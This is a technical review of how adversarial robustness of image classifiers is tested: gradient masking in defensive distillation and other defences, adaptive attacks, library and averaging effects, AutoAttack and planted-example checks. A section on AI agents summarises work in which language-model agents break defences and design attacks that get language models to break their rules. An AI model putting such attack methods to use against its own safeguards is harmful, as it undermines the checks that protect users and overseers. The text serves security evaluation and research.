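The best-known case is defensive distillation, the training method that Carlini and Wagner set out to break. It changes the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns logits into probabilities. The modified softmax divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

softmax(Z, T)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The method has four steps:

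1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

During training, the softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger in order to produce confident probabilities. At T = 1 the logits are no longer divided by 100, so they stay large. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. With logits that large, the softmax gives probabilities so close to 1 for the top class and 0 for the others that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds them to exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient rounds to zero as well.

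The original evidence for distillation as a defense came from an older attack called JSMA, which completely changes a few pixels. Distillation cut its success rate from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the other existing attacks, including FGSM and DeepFool, also failed against distilled models. Their own attack, which works on the logits, succeeded on every image in all three norms.

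The attack needed larger changes to fool the distilled networks, with the mean ℓ2 distance to a randomly chosen wrong class rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may have made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat harder to fool, but a distance of 0.60 spread over an image's 3,072 values is a typical change of less than 3 brightness levels out of 255 per value.

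The clearest evidence that the apparent robustness was an artefact comes from varying the temperature. In the original tests on MNIST, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their ℓ2 attack and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and mean distance, so raising the temperature made JSMA fail without moving the adversarial examples any further from the original images.

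JSMA needed only small changes to defeat defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax, computed gradients from the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. These changes raised the attack's success rate on a distilled MNIST network from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack had a lower success rate of 86% on an ordinary network, but they had tuned it for distilled ones.

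### The same effect with two pixels

Multiplying the score of the linear two-pixel classifier by 100 reproduces the problem:

s(x) = 100 × (3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.2)

The score keeps its sign at every point, so the boundary doesn't move and the input (0.6, 0.5) still has a minimum distortion of 0.2. But the input's score is now 100, and the gradient of the score is (300, −400).

Suppose that a program uses this score as class A's logit and 0 as class B's. The softmax gives class A a probability p of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰⁰), which falls short of 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Single precision, the 32-bit number format, has no value between 1 and roughly 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer stores p as exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is

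∇J = (p − 1) × (300, −400) = (0, 0)

The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image at every ε, and a tester would record perfect robustness. PGD does no better unless its random starting point lands near or beyond the boundary. Dividing the score by 100 before the softmax restores the original gradient, and FGSM works as before.

DeepFool still works if it uses the score directly. Its step is −(100/500²) × (300, −400) = (−0.12, 0.16), the same as before, because the factor of 100 cancels. If it uses the probabilities instead, the same formula divides by a gradient of length zero. DeepFool's failure on distilled networks therefore depended on the implementation, and two testers could both report "DeepFool" results for the same network and reach opposite conclusions. The Carlini-Wagner attack now finds the best change with any constant c of 0.0008 or more, whereas the original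 classifier required at least 0.08.

Carlini and Wagner noted that FGSM still failed on real distilled networks after the logits were divided by the temperature, so rounding doesn't fully explain the failure. They could not say why it still failed.

### Training on FGSM examples

Training can also give a network misleading gradients, without any change to its softmax. Goodfellow and colleagues' network made far fewer errors on FGSM examples after training on them. Training can produce this kind of improvement and still leave a network almost as easy to fool.

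A model can resist FGSM by exploiting its formula. FGSM uses the correct class y to compute the gradient, so the change it makes to an image can reveal that class. On the original two-pixel classifier, FGSM always lowers the first pixel and raises the second for an image of class A, and does the reverse for class B. A model that sees many such changes in training can learn to recognise the class from the change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They noticed it because their adversarially trained ImageNet models were more accurate on adversarial examples than on clean ones.

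An attack can avoid label leaking by stepping towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, since this does not require the correct label. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) identified a deeper problem that this does not fix. Training on one-step examples lowers the loss at the single point that the attack picks for each image. The model can do this by becoming robust, with a low loss everywhere within the budget, or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless point while the loss elsewhere in the budget stays high.

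They examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step adversarial examples with budgets of up to 16/256. The table compares its percentage error rate on ImageNet with that of an ordinary Inception v3. All the attacks use a budget of 16/256 and target the least likely class.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
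| One step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

Training removed nearly all the damage done by the one-step attack. Yet examples computed on a different network, without any access to the trained one, did more damage than the white-box attack. The attack in the last row uses half its budget on a step in a random direction, then takes one ordinary gradient step from there. It computes only one gradient, like FGSM, but still raised the trained network's error to 64.8%. This was more than the two-step attack achieved, so for this network a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient.

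The trained network's gradients were longer on average than the ordinary network's, 0.17 against 0.10, whereas distillation makes gradients vanish. But they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to an attacker. The average cosine between the one-step change and the change found by a multi-step attack fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether the adversarially trained network had learned to withstand the attack or to weaken it. One-step adversarial examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3 raised the error of an undefended Inception v4 to 39.2%, while those computed on the adversarially trained network raised it only to 31.1%. The attack therefore produced weaker examples when it used the adversarially trained network.

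Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way kept more than 90% accuracy against the attack it had trained on, but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. Researchers now call an abrupt form of this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses partway through training while accuracy under FGSM stays high. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the outcome as "(pseudo) robust". It proposes extra penalty terms during training and reports that they make networks resist multi-step attacks too. FGSM training can therefore make a network robust, but accuracy under FGSM isn't enough to tell whether it has done so.

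As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed mixing in examples computed on other, fixed networks, because training the model can't degrade those networks' gradients. On Inception v3, this reduced the worst error caused by any of 20 transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. White-box attacks with several steps, or with the random first step, remained about as effective as before.

### When the Carlini-Wagner attack fails too

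The Carlini-Wagner attack works on logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it, but it still needs a usable gradient. Suppose the original two-pixel classifier rounds its score to the nearest tenth. The boundary hardly moves, but the score is now flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there. FGSM leaves the input unchanged, DeepFool divides by zero, and the Carlini-Wagner search has no direction to follow. All three attacks fail, even though the nearest misclassified input is still about 0.2 away.

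An attacker can still estimate the slopes by comparing the score at points further apart. The score is 1.3 with the first pixel at 0.7 and 0.7 with it at 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The same comparison for the second pixel gives −4. These are the slopes of the classifier without rounding, and any of the three attacks can use them.

By 2018 many researchers were testing their defences against strong iterative attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, and still reporting high robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attackers, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six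 of the seven completely and one partly, within each defence's stated threat model.

They developed three techniques, each for a different obstacle:

- Where a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker runs the real step forwards but computes the gradient as though it were a similar smooth function.
- Where a defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, because the gradient for one draw is mostly noise.
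- Where a defence repeats a long computation and its gradients shrink to nothing or explode, the attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

The table shows what happened to four of the defences. The accuracies are percentages under attack.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
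|---|---|---|---|
| Coding pixels as strings of bits, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Rebuilding the image from patches or remaining pixels | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

The bit coding, known as thermometer encoding, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel either leave the string unchanged or flip a whole bit, so there is no gradient to follow. Even in the original results, adversarial examples computed on another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%, so the white-box attack must have missed some errors.

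Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients: a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, a one-step attack beats a multi-step attack, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget does not raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Poor attack settings can also produce the last sign, as they probably did for Zarras and colleagues. Gradients can be masked without any of these signs appearing, so their absence does not prove that a test was sound.

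### The thirteen defences of 2020

Authors responded by designing their own adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had made published results reliable. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) to cover a variety of ideas, and reduced the accuracy of all 13 substantially below the claimed figures.

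In some cases the original tests used a good attack but ran it on only part of the system. One defence, which compressed each image with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it, had a reported accuracy of more than 75% on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. The adversarial examples in those tests, some of them made with the ℓ0 version of Carlini-Wagner, were computed on the classifier alone and compressed afterwards. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the ℓ0 attack on the compression and the classifier together, it succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as on a network with no defence.

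Another defence added random noise to each input and rejected the input if the logits shifted too much, on the theory that adversarial examples are unusually fragile. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change, so its examples lie right next to the decision boundary and noise easily pushes them across it. PGD maximises the loss, so its examples have abnormally high confidence, which the same test also detects. The defence's claimed detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4% at a budget of 8/255. Instead of using these standard objectives, Tramèr and colleagues searched for changes that made the logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. They averaged the search over the noise, and the resulting examples always fooled the classifier and were never detected.

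### One defence in detail

The clearest case of deliberate masking is k-winners-take-all. Each layer of a neural network passes its outputs through a simple function before the next layer uses them. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced this function with one that keeps the layer's k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, which makes the network's scores jump. The researchers intended this, arguing that dense jumps would stop a gradient-based search while doing little harm to training.

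On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a k-winners-take-all network had a reported accuracy of 50.0% with adversarial training and 13.1% without it. The tests included PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and attacks transferred from an independently trained copy of the network.

Tramèr and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the published results. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner minimise ℓ2 distance, so they should do much worse than PGD when the score depends on an ℓ∞ budget. But they often came within a few percentage points of PGD, which suggested that PGD was underperforming. The attacks had used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Adversarial examples transferred from another network can also be weak evidence, because two networks with the same architecture may differ greatly inside.

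They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how the score changed as they moved away from an image in a random direction. Even within a change of 0.1%, the plot was a series of plateaus separated by jumps, much like the rounded two-pixel score. The gradient gave the slope of the current plateau but no information about the next one.

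Their final attack therefore ignored the individual plateaus and, at each step, estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 copies with random noise about as large as the budget. After 100 steps, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% on the network without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% on the network with it.

This takes about two million evaluations per image, so k-winners-take-all did make the attack require more computation. But it was proposed as a robust defense, and Athalye and colleagues argue that extra computing time doesn't count as robustness. Adversarial training alone gives roughly 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget, and it keeps most of that under strong attack. Adding k-winners-take-all removed almost all of this protection, presumably because the attack used in training could no longer find the examples the network needed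 to learn from.

Another of the 13 defences seemed robust because of numerical problems, much as distillation had. It combined many networks whose outputs formed an error-correcting code, and its program computed a sequence of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations, used the Carlini-Wagner penalty on the logits and restarted the attack several times for each wrong class. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

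In this case a simple calculation would have exposed the problem. The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same mid-grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The paper plotted accuracy against budget and cited the falling curve as evidence that the model's gradients were not masked.

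### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences they studied. A trustworthy score therefore required experts, who were scarce. Language-model agents have begun to reduce that need because they can read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such agents break defences for image classifiers. It has 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 from a self-study course that rewrites published defences in a simple form. An agent succeeds if it cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half its original value within a standard ℓ∞ budget. Together, the agents broke 87% of the course versions and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and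 30%.

An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. It breaks the task into four steps, and the counts are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real implementations:

1. Get the defended model to run on an image: 31 succeeded.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable: 22.
3. Run FGSM, to check that the gradient is a useful direction: 13.
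4. Extend it to PGD and break the defence: 11.

Most of the defences that survived did so because the agent could not run the code or obtain gradients from it, which is no evidence of robustness. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Where a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the correct fix. Finding that fix had been the hardest part of human experts' work in 2018 and 2020. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

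FGSM is useful in the third step as a check on the gradient. If moving the input once along the gradient has no effect, the tester should suspect the gradient and fix it before trusting the results of any stronger attack.

These results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and later work on language models suggests that agents can now do more. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods at getting language models to break their rules. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any defence. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three published language-model defences and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. Language-model defences need adaptive testing as much as image defences do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that none of 12 language-model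 defences withstood strong adaptive attacks.

Software can also check for masked gradients before a long attack begins. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines more than 50 attacks with a quick screen for masking, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged were correctly identified. This figure doesn't show how many masked models the screen misses.

### Why adversarial training has lasted

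Adversarial training with a strong multi-step attack is the main exception to the pattern of robustness scores that eventually collapse. In a 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and could not push its accuracy below the claimed level. It kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), while most of the other defences they tested at that budget fell below 10%. Mądry and colleagues had also checked their network for all five signs of masked gradients. A second defence based on adversarial training also survived, but the claim made for it was much weaker, at 16% accuracy with half the budget.

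It is harder for a network to pass multi-step training without becoming robust than it is with FGSM training. A network can resist a one-step attack by curving its loss surface near each image so that the gradient there is misleading. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and usually finds adversarial examples anyway, so the network has to lower the loss across much more of the allowed perturbation range.

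This result isn't guaranteed, however. Talluri cites 2025 research which found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, can mask gradients under certain settings. The same review cites work on diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. The defence's apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. Knowing the type of defence is therefore a poor substitute for testing the particular model.

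Even where adversarial training works as claimed, it gives only partial protection. A network that keeps 47% accuracy under attack still gets more than half of the test images wrong. MNIST scores can also overstate a model's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar ℓ∞ robustness on that dataset without adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), in its review of defences, still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not carry over to other threat models.

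## How much does the score depend on software, settings and averaging?

Even when a network's gradients are usable, as they usually are after adversarial training, its score depends on how the tester ran the attack. Two testers can run "Carlini-Wagner" on the same network and get different results because they used different software libraries or allowed different numbers of steps. If they ran several attacks, they may also have combined the results differently.

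### Comparing an attack with the best known result

Nobody knows the true minimum distortion for most images, so it is hard to say how far an attack's result is from it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and, for each image, kept the smallest successful change that any of them found. They then compared every attack with this combined result in place of the true minimum.

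Their measure, called optimality, uses the curve of accuracy against budget. Write ρ for the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ for the budget at which the combined result brings accuracy to zero. A is the area under one attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the combined curve:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100%. One that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

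Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and their best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so ε₀ is 4. With a clean accuracy of 100%, the area under a curve is the average distance, counting anything beyond ε₀ as ε₀. A* is therefore 2.5. An attack that finds distances of 2, 2, 4 and 4 has an area of 3, so its optimality is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%.

Optimality depends heavily on the hardest image, and it is not the share of images on which an attack succeeds. If the fourth image had a distance of 40 instead of 4, and the attack found it, the same attack would score 98%, even though it still finds a distance twice the best known one for the first image. An attack can therefore score close to 100% and still make sizeable errors at small budgets.

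Cinà and colleagues tested the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. One had no defence, and the other four included a recent adversarially trained network and the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. For attacks with a fixed budget, such as FGSM, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The table gives the average optimality over the five networks, in per cent.

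| Attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack tested | 92.9 | 97.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 64.8 to 81.8, depending on the library | 62.5 |
| FGSM | 37.9 | 62.9 |
| DeepFool | 40.6 (Foolbox), 32.3 (ART) | 46.8 |

The top attack in ℓ2 was DDN, which adjusts the direction and length of the change to the input separately. In ℓ∞, it was a targeted version of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its step size automatically.

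The pass limit weakens the Carlini-Wagner attack. Most libraries give it 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, but Cinà and colleagues cut this so that the whole search fitted within 2,000 passes. Their figures for the attack therefore come from a shorter search than its designers intended. The limit does not explain weak results from DeepFool or FGSM. On the undefended network, Foolbox's DeepFool used about 160 passes and stopped because it had crossed the boundary.

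One network also lowers DeepFool's average considerably. In Foolbox, DeepFool's optimality was 0.9% on k-winners-take-all and averaged about 50% on the other four networks. The best known result on k-winners-take-all is doubtful, since all the attacks in the comparison use gradients and Tramèr and colleagues needed a specially designed attack to break that defence.

### The same attack in different libraries

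FGSM is so simple that five libraries gave the same ℓ∞ result. The Carlini-Wagner attack has many more settings, and its ℓ2 results varied widely. The table gives the Carlini-Wagner attack's optimality on each network, in per cent.

| Library | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarially trained (2019) | k-winners-take-all | Adversarially trained (2023) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
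| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

No library is best on every network. CleverHans gives the highest figure on the 2019 network and the lowest on the certified one, while TorchAttacks does the reverse. A tester comparing these two networks could rank them differently after switching libraries.

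Cinà and colleagues traced some of the differences to the code. ART computes the gradients of two logits separately, although one combined gradient would be enough, so each Carlini-Wagner step needs two backward passes. On the undefended network, ART made 475 forward passes before reaching the limit, compared with 999 for AdvLib. Without a limit, this inefficiency would slow the attack but not necessarily make it less accurate.

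Default settings can matter even more. ART's version of APGD starts from five random points instead of the original's one, and the extra starts used up passes that the attack needed to search smaller budgets. Its optimality in ℓ1, a norm that adds up the sizes of all the changes, fell from 90.9% to about 26%. Under a fixed limit on passes, more restarts can make an attack much weaker, although they normally make it stronger. On ImageNet, the original APGD code used the cross-entropy loss and had an ℓ2 optimality of 36.2%, while AdvLib's version used a different loss by default and had 95.9%.

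An average can also hide a very poor result on one network. The AdvLib and ART versions of the ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack both had an average optimality of about 63%. On the 2019 adversarially trained network, however, ART's version had an optimality of 61.7% and AdvLib's 0.6%. AdvLib's version fooled that network on every image, but only with changes far larger than necessary, which its 100% success rate does not reflect.

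Some libraries contained errors. For example, TorchAttacks' DeepFool could crash partway through a batch of images. Other implementations return the last change they tried instead of the best one. AttackBench saved the best change even when the code didn't return it, so a tester who runs such code directly may get a worse result than the published one.

AttackBench's own tables also contain odd results. One APGD implementation is listed with 66.2% optimality on the undefended network, despite a 5.2% success rate and a single forward pass, a combination that the definition of optimality rules out. Differences of a few points between libraries probably mean little, but gaps of 20 or 50 points are harder to dismiss.

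### The DEEPSEC dispute

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC in 2019 as a uniform platform for testing models, with its own versions of many published attacks and defences. Carlini examined four of its attacks and one of its defences in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019) and found at least one serious flaw in each.

Ling and colleagues reported that FGSM at ε = 0.3 had a success rate of 30.4% on an MNIST network, meaning that it turned about 30% of the network's correct answers into wrong ones. Carlini's re-implementation of the attack reached 66% on the same network.

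Chance is unlikely to explain the re-implementation's 66% success rate. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times and found an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average. DEEPSEC reported no error bars, and a spread of 6.8 points is large enough to hide many of the differences it listed between attacks.

The other attacks had similar problems. JSMA, an older attack that changes a few pixels completely, succeeded on 76% of images in DEEPSEC and on 95% with the official CleverHans code. DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded on 82.4%, while earlier work had reached 100%.

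Errors in implementing a defence can also distort the comparison. DEEPSEC trained its version of Mądry and colleagues' defence for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, used a smaller network and mixed in clean images. A weaker form of adversarial training then appeared to beat it.

In DEEPSEC, Ling and colleagues also computed adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, instead of attacking the defended models directly. This tests whether examples transfer from one model to another, but they described the results as white-box.

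DEEPSEC's comparison of two attacks on an adversarially trained network was misleading because their success rates had different denominators. DEEPSEC counted only examples that had already fooled the undefended model, which left 134 of 1,000 images for a one-step attack and all 1,000 for its iterative version. The one-step attack fooled the defended network about 52 times (39%) and the iterative attack 163 times (16.3%), so the weaker one-step attack looked more than twice as strong.

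### Average accuracy and the worst case for each image

DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks. Carlini objected that security depends on the worst case, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works.

Suppose that a model classifies ten images correctly and a tester runs three attacks with the same norm and budget:

- attack A fools the model on images 1 to 4;
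- attack B fools it on images 3 to 6;
- attack C fools it on images 5 to 8.

The model keeps 60% accuracy under each attack, so the average and the lowest of the three accuracies are both 60%. But an attacker who can try all three attacks on each image succeeds on images 1 to 8. Only images 9 and 10 are still classified correctly, so the per-example worst-case accuracy is 20%.

This rule follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which counts an image as a failure if any attack on it succeeds. Averaging lets a tester make a model look more robust by adding useless attacks. For example, adding a fourth attack that never fools the model raises the average to 70%, while the worst case stays at 20%.

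The worst-case accuracy can't be worked out from the three separate accuracies. It would have been 60% if all the attacks had fooled the model on the same four images, and zero if they had overlapped as little as possible. When a paper lists accuracy under FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in three columns, readers can infer only that the worst-case accuracy is no higher than the lowest figure in the row, and even that holds only if all three columns use the same norm and budget.

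Averaging across norms makes the score even harder to interpret. DEEPSEC's average weighted ℓ∞ attacks at 50%, ℓ2 attacks at 45% and ℓ0 attacks at 5%. It would be the right figure for an attacker who picked a type of change at random in those proportions, but no real attacker does that. The worst case over several norms describes a possible attacker, but one with more freedom than any single budget allows. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models face attacks in several norms.

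### AutoAttack

By 2020 PGD was the usual test, and each research group chose its own settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size often stopped making progress after a few steps, so running it for longer did not help. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to choose:

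1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
2. APGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner do. It also tries nine wrong classes.
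4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 random trials per image and needs no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, so the final accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

The new loss deals with the scaling problem that defeated attacks on defensive distillation. With z_y for the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on for the logits in descending order, its basic form is

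DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5 because the factor cancels, but the gap in the Carlini-Wagner penalty would grow from 2 to 200. This loss needs a third class, so it does not work on a two-class model such as a malware detector.

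Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the best version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% and APGD left 54.00%. The figures were 50.42% and 49.46% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and 50.47% and 48.53% with DLR. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered the average by about four to five points, while APGD's automatic step size lowered it by one or two. The Carlini-Wagner loss was almost as good as DLR on average, but it could be up to 21 points worse on individual models.

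Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 models. A slightly slower version with more attacks found lower accuracy in all but one case. Some of the overestimates came from papers whose authors had tried to follow the published guidelines. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

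Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) based a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on AutoAttack and set it up with more than 120 evaluations. They run the test themselves instead of relying on submitted figures. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench remains the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

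### How close AutoAttack comes, and at which budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a large pool of minimum-norm attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, using the same optimality measure as AttackBench. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results into a curve.

In ℓ∞, AutoAttack's optimality was at least 98.29% on all 30 models, within two points of the best known result. The differences in accuracy were also small. At the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budgets, the researchers' own strongest set of attacks brought accuracy at most half a point below AutoAttack's figure on any model, and on many models AutoAttack was slightly stronger.

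The match was looser in ℓ2, with optimality as low as 93.67%. One ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at the reference budget, but 15.5% under the new set. On three other ImageNet models the difference was between 3 and 4.2 points, and on CIFAR-10 it was at most 1.5 points. All the ImageNet models had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which may be why their ℓ2 weaknesses were harder to find.

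The best known result also has limits. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of attacks contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients. The close agreement in ℓ∞ is good evidence about conventional adversarially trained networks but very little about unusual defences.

Even with a near-perfect attack, the order in which models rank for robustness depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack over a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two.

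The ranking of models can change with the attack budget. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against three norms kept 58.9%, but the second network does better at a larger budget. Counting every change in ranking would overstate the effect, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy, and at very large ones nearly every image fails and small differences decide the order. In ℓ∞, the researchers observed only one pair of models that swapped places beyond the reference budget.

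Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve. That removes the need to choose a budget, but the area is another average, combining budgets that matter to a user with budgets that don't. They advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

### Testing the attack itself

For a new kind of defence there may be no trustworthy best known result. The test with planted adversarial examples from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* doesn't need one. For each test image, the tester:

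1. keeps the defended network but removes its last layer;
2. draws random points well inside the perturbation budget, and others exactly at its edge;
3. trains a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the edge points another;
4. runs the original attack on this two-class model, to see whether it can find a point with the edge label.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the original image. If it cannot separate them, the tester skips the image.

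A random search with about the same number of tries shows whether the task is too easy. The tester can make it harder by adding more inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the edge points. An attack passes if it finds the planted weakness on at least 95% of images and does clearly better than random search.

When the researchers applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, 11 of the evaluations failed. One attack found the planted weakness on only 4% of images. Its code had a mistake that let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. After the researchers fixed the mistake and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted weakness. The robust accuracy of the defence, which nobody had broken before, dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

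Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack itself worked, but the code gave it the model's predicted class instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the model's existing mistakes. The test could not expose this because the planted model makes no mistakes on its clean images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the task harder. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that an attack is too weak, but passing is only weak evidence that it is strong enough.

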